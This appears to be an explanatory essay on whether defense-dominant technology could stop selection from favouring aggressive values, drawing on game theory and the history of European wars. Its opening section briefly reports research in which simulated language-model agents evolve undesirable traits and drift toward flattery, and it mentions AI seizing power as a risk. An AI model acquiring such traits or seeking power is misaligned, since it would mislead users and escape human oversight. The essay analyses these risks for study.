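# Defense-Dominant Technology and the Selection of Aggressive and Expansionist Values

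## What is the claim that cheap defense works against ruthless values?

The offense-defense balance is the cost of taking or breaking something compared with the cost of protecting it. Political scientists use the idea to study war between states, and other writers have applied it to computer networks, infectious disease and outer space. One measure is the attack-to-defense cost ratio, k, the amount an attacker must spend to overcome each unit spent on defense. If k is 5, a city that spends 10 million on its walls forces a besieger to spend 50 million to get in. A technology or domain is defense-dominant when k is well above 1, and offense-dominant when k is below 1.

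A few writers on the long-term future argue that cheap defense could stop competition from favoring violent and acquisitive groups, which have often displaced gentler ones. If defense becomes cheap enough, conquest is no longer profitable, and people with gentler values may be able to avoid being displaced without a world government to protect them or a treaty that everyone signs. This argument depends on a view of how values spread.

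### Selection and what it acts on

Selection is the process by which some strategies or values gain a larger share of resources because the agents that hold them survive, grow or attract imitators. An agent can be an organism, a state, a firm, an AI system or a whole civilization. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) follows the biologist Richard Lewontin in holding that selection requires agents to vary, to pass on their traits, and to propagate some more than others. The paper simulates a market with little beyond these conditions. Twenty language-model agents run arithmetic-answering services, each starting from a slightly altered copy of the same instructions. When an agent goes bankrupt, a newcomer replaces it, with instructions mutated from those of one of the five most profitable agents. The population developed undesirable traits that the set-up did not directly reward.

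The same conditions exist outside the laboratory. Firms fail, and states lose wars or copy the army that beat them. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats fine-tuning an earlier AI model and reusing its data and architecture as inheritance. The selection pressure comes from benchmark scores, which influence deployment and funding.

None of this acts on values directly. One ruler may invade a neighbor out of greed, another out of religious duty, and a third out of fear, but if they send the same army by the same route, they get the same result. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) uses economists' standard method for modeling the evolution of preferences, the indirect evolutionary approach, in which preferences shape behavior and the material payoffs of that behavior determine which preferences spread. Cheap defense would change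 those payoffs, so it could change which values spread without anyone being persuaded to adopt new ones. The paper's own result is a reason for caution, however. In its model, an AI makes cooperation credible, so people who cooperate only if others do will cooperate where they would otherwise have defected. This creates selection pressure against the preferences that made the AI valuable.

Researchers disagree about whether selection would make AI systems ruthless. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that a desire to dominate is typical of things that evolved by natural selection, whereas AI is selected for usefulness, which produces submission and flattery. That seems right for a chatbot whose maker withdraws it when customers complain, but it is less reassuring for a system that a conquering state would find useful. The simulated market also suggests that selection for profit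 can produce traits that nobody asked for. The argument about defense does not depend on resolving this disagreement, because it already applies to human states and firms.

The claim does depend on distinguishing aggression from expansion. Aggression is taking, or trying to take, resources that another agent already holds, as when a kingdom annexes a neighbor's province. If it succeeds, and the attacker can control and use what it took, the result is conquest. Expansion is gaining resources without attacking anyone, either by growth, as when a kingdom drains its own marshes, or by settling what nobody holds.

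### The worry about competition, and an optimistic reply

*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a Center for the Governance of AI paper by Guive Assadi, uses early farmers as its main historical example. Farming produced more food per unit of land than foraging, so farming societies grew larger, and when their growth led to fights with hunter-gatherers over land, they tended to win. The foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. On this reading, nobody chose the change, and most people would probably have refused it if given the choice.

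Assadi calls a future of this type an evolutionary future, in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The definition leaves open whether such a future is bad. The worry is that competitive success and moral worth are different properties, so there is no particular reason to expect strong pressure toward the first to produce the second. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, digital minds lose the capacity for conscious experience because it does not help them compete.

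Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, at some economic cost in Assadi's view, yet no rival displaces them for it. Assadi replies to this apparent counterexample that the present may be an unusual period. Wealth per person is far above subsistence, which leaves room for uncompetitive choices, and technology changes too fast for any set of practices to take over before the conditions that favored it pass. If growth and invention eventually slow, competitive pressure may return. Assadi admits that this is speculative, though the belief that humanity will choose its future is speculative too.

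In *Why might the future be good?*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2013) takes a more hopeful view. An agent that wants to fill the universe with happy people has the same reasons to survive, gather resources and defend itself as one that wants to fill it with copies of itself, so the two should behave much alike until they use what they have gathered. Christiano argues that if history looks different, it is because animals and humans have been limited in ways that such agents need not be. Animals do not plan backward from distant goals, and humans do so poorly, so selection favored those whose drives led them to multiply. Humans also cannot pass their values on faithfully to their children or to the staff of the foundations they leave behind. Without those limits, selection should no longer favor any values except patience, because those who care most about the far future do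 most to shape it.

This became known as the strategy-stealing assumption. Christiano's version for AI, in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), holds that for any strategy an AI with the wrong values could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use a counterpart to capture similar influence. Wei Dai objected that people may not understand a complex or subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Dai also distinguished the claim that humans would capture equal influence from the stronger claim that things would then turn out well. Christiano added that the assumption could also fail if people handed their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

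Copying the most successful strategy is also a problem for a kind agent when that strategy is conquest. If the agent doesn't enslave its neighbors, it falls behind, and if it is willing to enslave them, it has given up much of what made it kind. The plan also requires a point at which the agent can stop accumulating resources. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi describes a version credited to the researcher Carl Shulman, in which an agent accumulates resources until it is safe from its adversaries and then turns to doing good. An agent that is never safe would never make that turn. Cheap defense would address both problems by making conquest a strategy not worth copying and by keeping the agent safe.

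### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi argues that any of three conditions could, in principle, prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Strong multilateral coordination could do the same by agreement. Assadi's small-scale example is the fishing community of Alanya, Turkey, where, starting in the 1970s, licensed fishers drew lots for numbered fishing spots, moved over one spot each day and enforced the scheme themselves. The third condition, a strong defensive advantage, does not require anyone else to take part, because a community that can ignore its competitors and still decide what happens in its own territory has no collective problem to solve.

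The historical precedent is the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers from arable land on the major continents, but they could not reach the most remote islands until ocean navigation improved. Foraging continued there, and some Andamanese still forage. For practical purposes k was enormous, because farmers could not have landed an army there for any amount of money. So an uncompetitive way of life can survive after its competitors have won everywhere else if the barrier is good enough. But the islanders had not built their barrier and could not maintain it, and it failed when other people's ships improved. Assadi therefore asks for an advantage that is stable as well as strong.

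In the interview, Assadi extends the idea by imagining that every state owns a bomb that could destroy the world and can threaten to use it against any invader. Assadi also mentions researcher Lukas Finnveden's remark that "defensive" is a strange word for such a weapon. The word is strange because the bomb deters by threat and doesn't make the border any harder to cross for an attacker willing to bet that the state won't use it.

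From the three conditions Assadi derives a lower bound. Suppose that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all of them are absent. Its probability is then at least the probability that all of them are absent:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

This is only a lower bound because a world government, for instance, might exist and still fail to restrain competition. Assadi does not argue for particular numbers, so the numbers here are illustrative. If the three factors are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, their product is 0.21. That figure assumes that neither extinction nor a seizure of power by uncontrolled AI comes first. If the chance of such an event is 20 percent, the bound becomes 0.21 × 0.8 = 0.168, or about 17 percent. If defense looks far more promising, so that the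 last factor is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the product drops to 0.042 and the adjusted bound to about 3.4 percent.

Assadi concludes that one needs a specific set of highly confident beliefs to dismiss the possibility, but the arithmetic requires somewhat less confidence than that. Someone who is 80 percent sure of each condition, given that the ones before it have failed, gets 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or under one percent, though this is only a lower bound and the true probability could be higher. It is also a mistake to change one factor and hold the rest fixed. As Assadi notes, the more technology favors defense, the faster one country would have to outgrow the others to overwhelm them, so cheap defense makes a world government by conquest less likely. If this raises the first factor from 0.6 to 0.8, the product in the optimistic case is 0.056 rather than 0.042, which is still a large improvement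 on 0.21.

### The argument in steps

Assadi's concern is with competition in general. The narrower argument about ruthless values runs as follows.

1. Some values help their holders to conquer, and where conquest pays, those values gain a larger share of resources.
2. When k is high enough, conquest costs more than it yields.
3. Agents who would live by conquest then gain nothing from it, and peaceful agents keep what they hold.
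4. Peaceful agents who keep what they hold can spend it on their own ends, and need not match their rivals' ruthlessness to survive.
5. Therefore, when k is high enough, ruthless values lose the advantage that conquest gave them, with no need for a world government or a universal agreement.

The argument shows that easy defense selects against rulers who attack regardless of losses, but not against ruthless rulers who calculate. Consider one ruler who loves war and another who only wants to be rich. When defense is easy, the first still attacks, wastes armies and loses ground, so selection works against that ruler's values. The second sees that attacking would be a losing venture and stays home, as greedy as before and no poorer. Selection acts on strategies, and this ruler has changed strategy. Gentle values therefore get at most a draw against calculating ruthlessness. The argument also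 does not show that anyone can raise k on purpose, which is the aim of defensive accelerationism (d/acc), a program of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain.

The steps also leave several premises unstated, including that rivals want gain. Step 2 weighs the losses from conquest against the gains, and that comparison will not deter an attacker who wants to kill a neighbor more than rob it. It may not deter coercion either, which is gaining a concession by threatening harm, because a ruler who can extort tribute from a city doesn't need to capture it.

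Each domain has its own k, although the steps use a single number for the whole world. A country with impassable borders may have computers that any competent intruder can enter, or a population with no protection against a new virus. The argument holds only if every important domain is defensible, or at least if weakness in one domain doesn't expose what the others protect.

The claim also requires that ruthless values gain their advantage by taking from others, not by growing. Assadi concedes this difficulty in the interview. Under a rule of first possession, where whoever grabs a star keeps it permanently and nobody may use violence, selection could still favor the agents who most want to grab. These could include agents with locust-like values, who want only growth and consumption for their own sake. Raising k would make no difference, because it only increases the resources needed for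 an attack, and nobody attacks. Assadi's tentative answer, again following Shulman, is that obsession may not help much in such a race, since a patient agent can grab just as fast and use the resources later.

Finally, the defenders have to deserve protection. The five steps don't cover what peaceful agents do within their own territory. A regime that starves its own subjects but doesn't try to conquer its neighbors counts as peaceful under the argument, and a high k protects it from liberators as effectively as from conquerors.

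## How cheap must defense be before aggression stops paying?

The argument holds only if k is high enough that an attacker loses more than it gains from conquest. The required value depends on what the attacker wants, what resources it has, and whether the defender maintains its defenses once the danger has faded.

### The price of safety

A town holds wealth worth V and spends d of it on walls. A raider must spend k times d to break through, and then takes V. A raider who cares only about gain stays home once the cost of breaking in reaches the value of the loot, k × d ≥ V, so the cheapest safe wall costs

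d = V/k

If V is 100 and k is 10, safety costs 10 and the town keeps 90. If k is 1.25, safety costs 80. If k is 0.8, safety would cost 125, which is more than the town owns. Defense becomes possible when k passes 1, but it leaves the town with most of its wealth only when k is well above 1.

In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann use a ratio close to k for wars over territory.

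Some attackers want more than gain. *War or peace?* (2006), a philosophical analysis of anarchy, criticizes earlier work for assuming that everyone has the same preferences about war and peace. It distinguishes moderates, who most want mutual cooperation, from dominators, who would rather exploit others. A dominator who values conquest for itself may spend its whole budget, B, however little there is to take. The town is then safe only if k × d exceeds B, so safety costs just over B/k. The table shows this cost for a town worth 100.

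| k | Raider who wants only gain | Conqueror with a budget of 500 | Conqueror with a budget of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 125 | 625 | 2,500 |
| 1.25 | 80 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| 50 | 2 | 10 | 40 |

At k = 10, the town can hold off the poorer conqueror by spending half its wealth, but it can't hold off the richer one, who has 2,000. To survive the richer one, it needs k to be greater than B/V, which is 20. Ten such towns could pay for a wall costing 200 by contributing 20 each, provided that one wall protects them all. But they would have to agree on who pays, and cheap defense was attractive because each town could protect itself without such an agreement.

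Selection works against a conqueror who spends 2,000 to take 100, but that doesn't help the town it has taken.

### When spending buys only a chance of winning

In this model a wall either holds or fails. Economists who study conflict usually assume that arms buy a probability of winning, and they call the formula that converts one into the other a contest success function. The most common version, according to Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, gives side 1 a probability of winning equal to

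G₁ᵐ / (G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ)

where G₁ and G₂ are the two sides' arms and m is the decisiveness of fighting. A side with twice as many arms wins 59 percent of the time if m is 0.5, 67 percent if m is 1, and 89 percent if m is 3.

Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, uses "anarchy" for any system in which participants seize and defend resources with no authority above them. Such a system lasts only if decisiveness (m) is low enough and incomes stay above the minimum needed to live. Otherwise it gives way to a hierarchy or to "amorphy", in which nobody holds resources long enough to defend them, as with fish feeding in the open sea.

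The formula treats the two sides alike, but it is easy to add a defensive advantage. Let the defender's arms carry a weight φ and the attacker's a weight 1 − φ, so that φ is the defender's chance of winning when both have equal arms. For an even chance, the attacker must then outspend the defender by a factor of

k = (φ / (1 − φ))^(1/m)

If φ is 0.75, k is 3 when m is 1, 9 when m is 0.5, and about 1.7 when m is 2. So a defender who wins three-quarters of equal fights may have a large or small cost advantage, depending on how much extra arms matter. In 2006 Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of these functions, which is a reason to doubt any precise value of k for a real war.

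Uncertainty also changes the price of safety. In a model by Chowdhury and Topolyan (2025), in *The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma*, an attacker and a defender each divide fixed resources between weapons and consumer goods. If the attacker wins, it takes whatever goods the defender has produced. Suppose that a unit of attacking effort costs k times as much as a unit of defensive effort, and that m is 1. The attacker's best reply is then to do nothing once the defender spends

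d = V/(k + 1)

The defender must spend 9.1 when k is 10 and 44.4 when k is 1.25. This is less than V/k because an attacker can't steal money already spent on walls. The defender can still make itself safe when k is below 1, but it keeps less than half its wealth.

Yet this model has no peaceful equilibrium. If the attacker isn't going to attack, the defender does best to spend nothing, and an undefended holding is worth attacking at any k. So when both sides choose at the same time, both spend. Cheaper defense does make aggression smaller and less successful. For V = 100, raising k from 1.25 to 10 cuts the attacker's spending from 16.8 to 7.1 and its chance of winning from 34 to 8 percent, while the defender's spending falls from 25.6 to 7.7.

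The result changes if the defender builds first and the attacker can see the defenses. With the same payoffs, the defender keeps √(k × d × (V − d)) on average as long as attacking is still worthwhile. This amount rises with d until d reaches half of V. If k is above 1, a smaller d is enough to stop attacks, so the defender does best by deterring them completely. At k = 10, it spends 9.1 and keeps 90.9 for certain, compared with an average of 84.5 when both sides choose at once.

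*Swords or Plowshares?* (Grossman and Kim 1995) distinguishes offensive weapons from fortifications and analyzes the possibility of a "nonaggressive equilibrium", in which nobody puts resources into offensive weapons and property is fully secure. *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)* (Duffy and Kim 2003) describes a related experiment by Carter and Anderton. One player divided resources between production and defense, and an opponent who had seen that choice then decided how much to devote to predation. Making predation more effective relative to defense changed the amount of predation, as the theory implied.

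### What happens when aggressors become rare

A model of one attacker and one defender can't show how common aggression will be in a population. The standard tool for that question is the Hawk-Dove game, which grew out of 1973 work by the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price. Two animals meet over a resource worth V. A hawk fights until it wins or suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by C. A dove displays but retreats if its opponent fights. Each entry is the average payoff to the animal named on the left.

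| | Meets a hawk | Meets a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

If a fraction p of the population are hawks, a hawk gets p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V on average and a dove gets (1 − p)V/2, where V is the value of the resource and C is the harm from injury. These averages are equal when p = V/C, and the population settles there if C is greater than V. With V at 100, hawks make up half the population if C is 200 and a tenth if C is 1,000. Raising C makes hawks rarer but never eliminates them, because a lone hawk among doves takes the whole resource every time without a fight.

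Doves are vulnerable because they don't defend anything. Biologists later added a strategy called "bourgeois", which fights for what it already holds and yields what another animal holds. When C is greater than V, a hawk that enters a bourgeois population does worse than the animals already there, so hawks can't spread.

Selection against aggressors can still be slow. Suppose that peaceful agents grow by 3.0 percent a year after paying for their defenses, and that aggressive agents, who also pay for attacks that fail, grow by 2.5 percent. Over 200 years, peaceful wealth multiplies by about 369 and aggressive wealth by about 140. If each group starts with half of all wealth, the aggressors still hold 27 percent at the end, and it takes nearly a thousand years for their share to fall below one percent. The peaceful agents' advantage would disappear if attacks brought in half a percent of the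 aggressors' wealth each year.

The same arithmetic favors communities that neglect defense while nobody attacks. Suppose a community that stops maintaining its walls saves enough to grow by 3.2 percent a year. Over 200 years without attacks, its wealth multiplies by 544, while that of its fortified neighbors multiplies by 369. Undefended communities therefore become more common, much as animals on islands without predators can lose their defenses. Aggression then pays again, however high k is, because k multiplies a defense that is now zero.

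The model that Duffy and Kim tested shows how far this can go. Each person chooses to be a producer or a predator, and producers divide their time between production and defense. A parameter θ measures how effective predators are relative to defense, so it plays roughly the part of 1/k. Predation pays less than production once D, the ratio of defensive to productive time, exceeds θ. But a producer who decides alone does best to choose

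D = √(θP)

where P is the number of predators per producer. Take θ = 0.1, which corresponds to k = 10. With one predator for every 40 producers, each producer chooses D = √(0.1 × 0.025) = 0.05. That is only half of what would make predation unprofitable, so more people become predators. In equilibrium both D and P equal θ, and predators make up θ/(1 + θ) of the population, or about 9 percent. Even with a tenfold advantage for defense, about one person in eleven lives by theft.

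Duffy and Kim set θ at 3.4, which strongly favors predators and gives a predicted predator share of 77 percent. Three groups of ten people played 30 rounds, with neutral labels in place of words like "predator". Results were generally near the prediction, but producers often defended too little, which drew in too many predators. In a few rounds of one session, everyone chose predation, so there was nothing to steal.

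Three more groups had an eleventh member, whose earnings matched those of the producers and who set the level of defense for all of them before the others chose their roles. These groups almost eliminated predation. This took a lot of defense, because players could set it only in steps of ten percentage points, and the lowest step that made predation unprofitable was 80 percent of a producer's time. Even so, the theory implies nearly four times as much output as in anarchy. Some of the eleventh members still tried to cut defense, hoping to reach a world that needed none, but they had little success.

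The eleventh player amounts to a small government. This is compatible with relying on cheap defense, because each community can have its own government to maintain its walls, with no government over them all. The governments would then be the ones tempted to cut spending, but long-lasting defenses would reduce that temptation, since neglecting a wall that needs no upkeep saves no money. In a separate paper on territorial disputes, Grossman includes the depreciation and obsolescence of fortifications among the factors that affect whether states can settle peacefully. He also notes that even peaceful settlements rarely leave the border unfortified.

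### When both sides spend more

So far k has been a fixed number. In the common contest formula, doubling both sides' arms leaves their chances unchanged, because only the ratio of their arms matters. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, drop this assumption and ask what happens when both sides invest more.

Their main example is a ground invasion. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it has to spread its forces along a front, while the attacker can concentrate. The defender has the advantage at any one point, but only so many troops can usefully fight there. In their illustration, the front has ten points, the attacker needs a two-to-one advantage to break through at any of them, and one unit is the largest force that can fight at a single point. If the attacker aims to get half a unit past the line, the formula gives these results.

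| Defender's total force | Attacking force needed | k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 0.73 |
| 4.5 | 5.0 | 1.11 |
| 5 | No force is enough | No upper limit |

With a total force of 1, the defender has 0.1 at each of the ten points. Those troops can destroy an attacking force of 0.2, so an attacker who sends 0.7 to one point gets 0.5 through. With a total force of 5, the defender has 0.5 at each point, enough to destroy the largest force that can attack there. Between these totals, k first falls and then rises steeply, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling. Most of the table is offense-dominant even though the defender has a two-to-one advantage at every point, because the defender must guard all ten points and the attacker can choose one.

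Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with France's Maginot Line, a chain of forts that left the Belgian border uncovered. Cost was a significant reason for the gap, which the German plan of 1940 depended on. They think France would plausibly have done better if both sides had had twice the resources. The Normandy landings of 1944 show how an attacker can exploit the same problem. The Allies deceived Germany into spreading its troops among many possible landing places, then concentrated their own forces so heavily that one beach became congested.

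Four conditions are enough to produce the pattern. A fully defended point must be almost impossible to breach, and the defender must be able to cover every point if it spends enough. Some lower level of spending must leave gaps the attacker can exploit, and the attack must fail unless it gets through somewhere. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in the search for unknown software flaws, where a defender who finds nearly all of them leaves few for an attacker.

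Missile defense probably fails the second condition. Suppose the defender fires one interceptor at every incoming missile, and each has a 90 percent chance of stopping its target. On average, one missile gets through if 10 come, and 100 get through if 1,000 come. Firing more interceptors per missile would help, but a ship probably couldn't surround itself with a solid wall of them, because they would get crowded and might hit one another. So as both sides add missiles and interceptors, more missiles hit. Defensive drones might do better, since they can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn.

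Greater wealth therefore helps defenders most when the front is limited. If a society's frontier grows as fast as its ability to guard it, gaps in its defense may remain. The models also simplify a great deal. They treat a conflict as a single round, and Garfinkel and Dafoe decline to say whether the pattern makes war more or less likely.

*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models how the balance affects the welfare of two states that choose how heavily to arm and then whether to attack. States fare best when defense has a strong advantage, because a small amount of arms keeps the peace. They fare worse when offense has a strong advantage, since war is likely, though wars tend to be short and small. They fare worst between these extremes, where they need heavy arms to deter attack and the wars that do occur are large.

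The simple cost model has a similar difficulty just above k = 1. If k rises from 0.8 to 1.25, the town can deter a raider, but doing so leaves it with only 20 of its 100. If raids were rare or took only part of what it owned, the town might have been richer without the wall.

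## Do states fight less when defense has the advantage?

Offense-defense theory is the hypothesis that war is more likely when conquest is easy. Political scientists have argued about it since the 1970s, mostly using evidence from Europe. The theory includes a reason for peaceful states to attack, which the model of the town and the raider left out. A state that wants nothing its neighbors have may still invade them if it expects them to invade first. If that is right, a low k rewards ruthless rulers and also makes mild ones behave ruthlessly.

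### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) begins with a story from Rousseau. Hunters who work together can trap a stag and eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, yet each will go after a rabbit if he suspects another is about to. States are worse off than the hunters, partly because no government can bind its successors, so a neighbor that is content today may not be in ten years.

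States also face the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors. But Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and the same ships could raid any coast and cut off any rival's trade and colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was half right, because the German fleet was aimed at Britain but the British often forgot that Germany's colonies and trade were already vulnerable to their own navy.

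The same oversight appears in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It covered what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it recommended building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

Fear is strongest in states that are easy to destroy. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could be relaxed about upheavals on the Continent because it would have time to stop an aggressor once its intentions were clear. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, would not have that time. Its statesman Metternich claimed a right to supervise the internal affairs of smaller states, a doctrine that British leaders rejected. Jervis traces the difference to Britain's island position and political stability. This is encouraging for the argument about values, because it suggests that security can make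 a state act more gently even when its rulers are no kinder than anyone else's.

### Four possible worlds

Jervis separates two questions about the offense-defense balance. The first is about spending and amounts to whether k is above or below 1. The second is whether a state does better to strike or to wait with the forces it already has.

Whether an arms race dies out depends on how much each side must spend to offset the other's spending. Suppose each side restores its security by spending 1/k dollars for every dollar the other adds. If k is 2 and one side adds $100 million, the other responds with $50 million, which provokes another $25 million, and so on, for a total of about $200 million. If k is 0.8, each response is a quarter larger than the increase that provoked it, so $100 million leads to $125 million, then to $156 million, and the race continues until one side runs out of money.

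How states act in a crisis depends on whether striking first gives them an advantage. If waiting means losing, a state that fears an attack has to attack first. If attackers usually fail, that state can man its defenses instead, and its neighbors can do the same without alarming it.

Jervis then adds a second variable, which is whether states can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. The two variables together produce four worlds.

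| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive arms look alike | Arms races are likely, crises turn into wars, and peaceful states must act like aggressors | Peaceful states still threaten one another somewhat, but all of them can probably be secure |
| Offensive and defensive arms look different | Peaceful states can show their intentions, and aggressors give warning, but aggression may succeed | Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms, and aggressors reveal themselves by buying them |

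Jervis thinks most of history belongs in the top right cell. Fortifications and natural obstacles usually make attacking harder than defending, but states also keep armies and mobile guns that can support an attack. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera also holds that conquest is almost never easier than defense. *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998) therefore uses "offense dominant" for times when conquest is merely easier than usual, a looser meaning than a k below 1.

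States have fought many wars while k was above 1. The historical debate is mostly about whether a fall in k from, say, 3 to 1.5 makes war more likely. It offers little direct evidence about a k of 20 or 50, which a small community facing a rich conqueror may need.

### Why easy conquest might cause war

Van Evera lists ten ways in which easy conquest leads to war. The most obvious is that aggression succeeds more often and with smaller losses, which may tempt even fairly moderate states to try it. Fear also makes war more likely. States with weak borders want buffer zones, strong points and raw materials. They also resist a neighbor's gains more fiercely, because a small conquest can supply the means for a larger one.

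Timing also matters more when offense has the advantage. Suppose a surprise attack would turn a two-to-one disadvantage into a two-to-one advantage. This changes little if invaders need to outnumber defenders by three to one, but if they need only 1.5 to one, the surprise attack decides which side can conquer the other, so each has a strong reason to strike first. Slower shifts in power also matter more, so a declining state has more reason to fight before it becomes weaker.

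When conquest is easy, diplomacy also suffers. Governments present rivals with faits accomplis, which are hard to retreat from. They negotiate less and break more agreements, because cheating brings larger rewards. They keep more secrets, so opponents can more easily misjudge their strength. They also build arms faster. The tenth effect is that easy conquest reinforces itself, because states buy offensive weapons and feel obliged to support even allies who start wars.

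Van Evera acknowledges one way that a defensive advantage can make war more likely. Peaceful states hurry to help an aggressor's victims when conquest looks easy, because they may be next. If defense looks strong, each state expects to manage alone, so an aggressor can attack its victims one at a time. Van Evera considers this effect weaker than the others combined, but it counts against the hope that easy defense will let communities ignore one another.

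In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon objected that easy conquest should make states cautious, because a state that goes to war risks losing everything. Van Evera accepts the logic but replies that there are very few historical examples of policymakers citing easy conquest as a reason for caution. The formal model by Bressler and colleagues supports Van Evera at the extremes of the offense-defense balance.

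Van Evera tested the theory by scoring the balance between offense and defense among Europe's great powers in eight periods. His scores combined military factors, such as weapons and doctrine, with diplomatic ones, such as defensive alliances.

| Period | Whom the balance favored | Whom leaders thought it favored | Warfare among great powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Neither clearly | Neither clearly | Medium |
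| 1792–1815 | Aggressors | Aggressors | High |
| 1816–56 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1856–71 | Aggressors | Aggressors | Medium |
| 1871–90 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defenders | Aggressors | High |
| 1919–45 | Aggressors | Aggressors | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defenders | Defenders | Low |

Warfare was low in every period when leaders believed defenders had the advantage, and medium or high in all the others. Van Evera concludes that beliefs about the offense-defense balance affect war even more than the balance itself. But belief and reality differ in only one period, 1890–1918, so the comparison between them rests on that period alone. The scores are also Van Evera's own estimates, made with knowledge of which periods were violent.

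Comparing countries gives the theory some further support. Prussia, later Germany, had the least defensible borders and the most tempting opportunities to attack, and by Van Evera's count it started the most major wars. Spain, Sweden and Switzerland, protected by mountains or water, fought very little. The comparison is suggestive, but these countries also differed in other ways that may explain the pattern.

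### What leaders believed in 1914 and 1939

By 1914 technology strongly favored the defense on the western front. Accurate fast-firing rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and trenches protected defenders. Defenders could also bring up reserves by rail faster than invaders could, because retreating armies destroyed the track behind them and different countries used different gauges.

Before the First World War, most European decision makers wrongly expected the next war to resemble Bismarck's victories, which had been quick, decisive and won with fairly small losses. All the European powers adopted offensive doctrines. In 1913 General Joseph Joffre argued that France needed a larger standing army because the outcome would be settled before the reservists had mobilized, which would take three to four weeks. When the crisis came in July 1914, Russia and France mobilized early to avoid losing the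 first move.

Jervis argues that leaders who understood the technology would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. Each side could have done this without giving the other any more reason to strike. War might have broken out anyway, but the governments would have had more time to negotiate and a better idea of how much they would lose if the talks failed.

At sea, everyone knew that submarines, mines and coastal fortifications made it impossible to destroy an enemy fleet in its harbors, so at the start of the war each navy prepared to defend itself. Yet the same governments were impatient to act on land that summer. This difference is good evidence that beliefs about the balance between offense and defense affected how governments behaved, though it can't show that different beliefs about land war would have kept the peace.

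There are also reasons to doubt that a mistake about machine guns fully explains the First World War. Jervis concedes that the theory can't easily explain why the same powers got through earlier crises without war. Not everyone was optimistic, either. Grey foresaw a catastrophe, and the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, also feared the consequences.

Once the fighting began, the actual advantage of defense helped the invader. Germany had seized part of France in its first advance and then dug in, which made it very hard for Britain and France to push the Germans out. Jervis suggests that the two sides failed to negotiate partly because they kept hoping for a breakthrough that would restore the advantage of attack.

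Britain and France learned from this war to trust the defense, and between the wars they adopted a more relaxed military posture. If Germany had been satisfied with its borders, Jervis writes, both sides could have felt secure behind their fortifications. But Hitler was not satisfied, and Germany devoted money and attention to finding a way around the stalemate. It developed blitzkrieg, fast attacks combining tanks and infantry. Meanwhile, the other powers did less to stop German gains because those gains looked less frightening from behind strong defenses. When k is high, therefore, states have the least reason to watch an aggressive neighbor, even though the most aggressive state has the strongest reason to look for a way to lower k.

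Whether a war starts seems to depend more on beliefs about the offense-defense balance than on the balance itself. The actual balance has more effect on what the attacker gets from the war, which is what selection depends on. An attacker who misjudges the balance may lose and so leave fewer imitators, but only after the war has been fought. A defensive advantage can prevent the war only if would-be attackers know about it.

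### Measuring the balance

Critics have long doubted that anyone can determine the offense-defense balance at a given time. In 1984 the political scientist Jack Levy complained that writers used the term in incompatible ways. Some meant the ease of taking territory, and others meant the character of particular weapons, the resources needed to attack relative to those needed to defend, or the benefit of striking first. The same period could therefore favor offense under one definition and defense under another.

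Glaser and Kaufmann replied by settling on a single ratio of costs, which is close to k. The ratio depends on how much territory the attacker wants. They also assume that both sides use their forces about as well as they can, so that the ratio measures their situation rather than their generals' skill. They argue that critics have exaggerated how hard the ratio is to estimate.

Agreeing on a ratio to measure the offense-defense balance would matter because other reasonable measures can rank the same cases differently. Van Evera offers two measures: an aggressor's chance of conquering a target with equal resources, and the resource advantage it needs for a given chance of success. Suppose that, with equal forces, defenders win 75 percent of the time in one period and 70 percent in another. The first period is safer by that measure. But if extra arms matter greatly in the first period (m =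 2 in the contest formula) and little in the second (m = 0.5), an attacker needs 1.7 times the defender's arms for an even chance in the first period and 5.4 times as many in the second. The second period is therefore much safer when measured by the advantage an attacker needs.

### Does technology set the balance?

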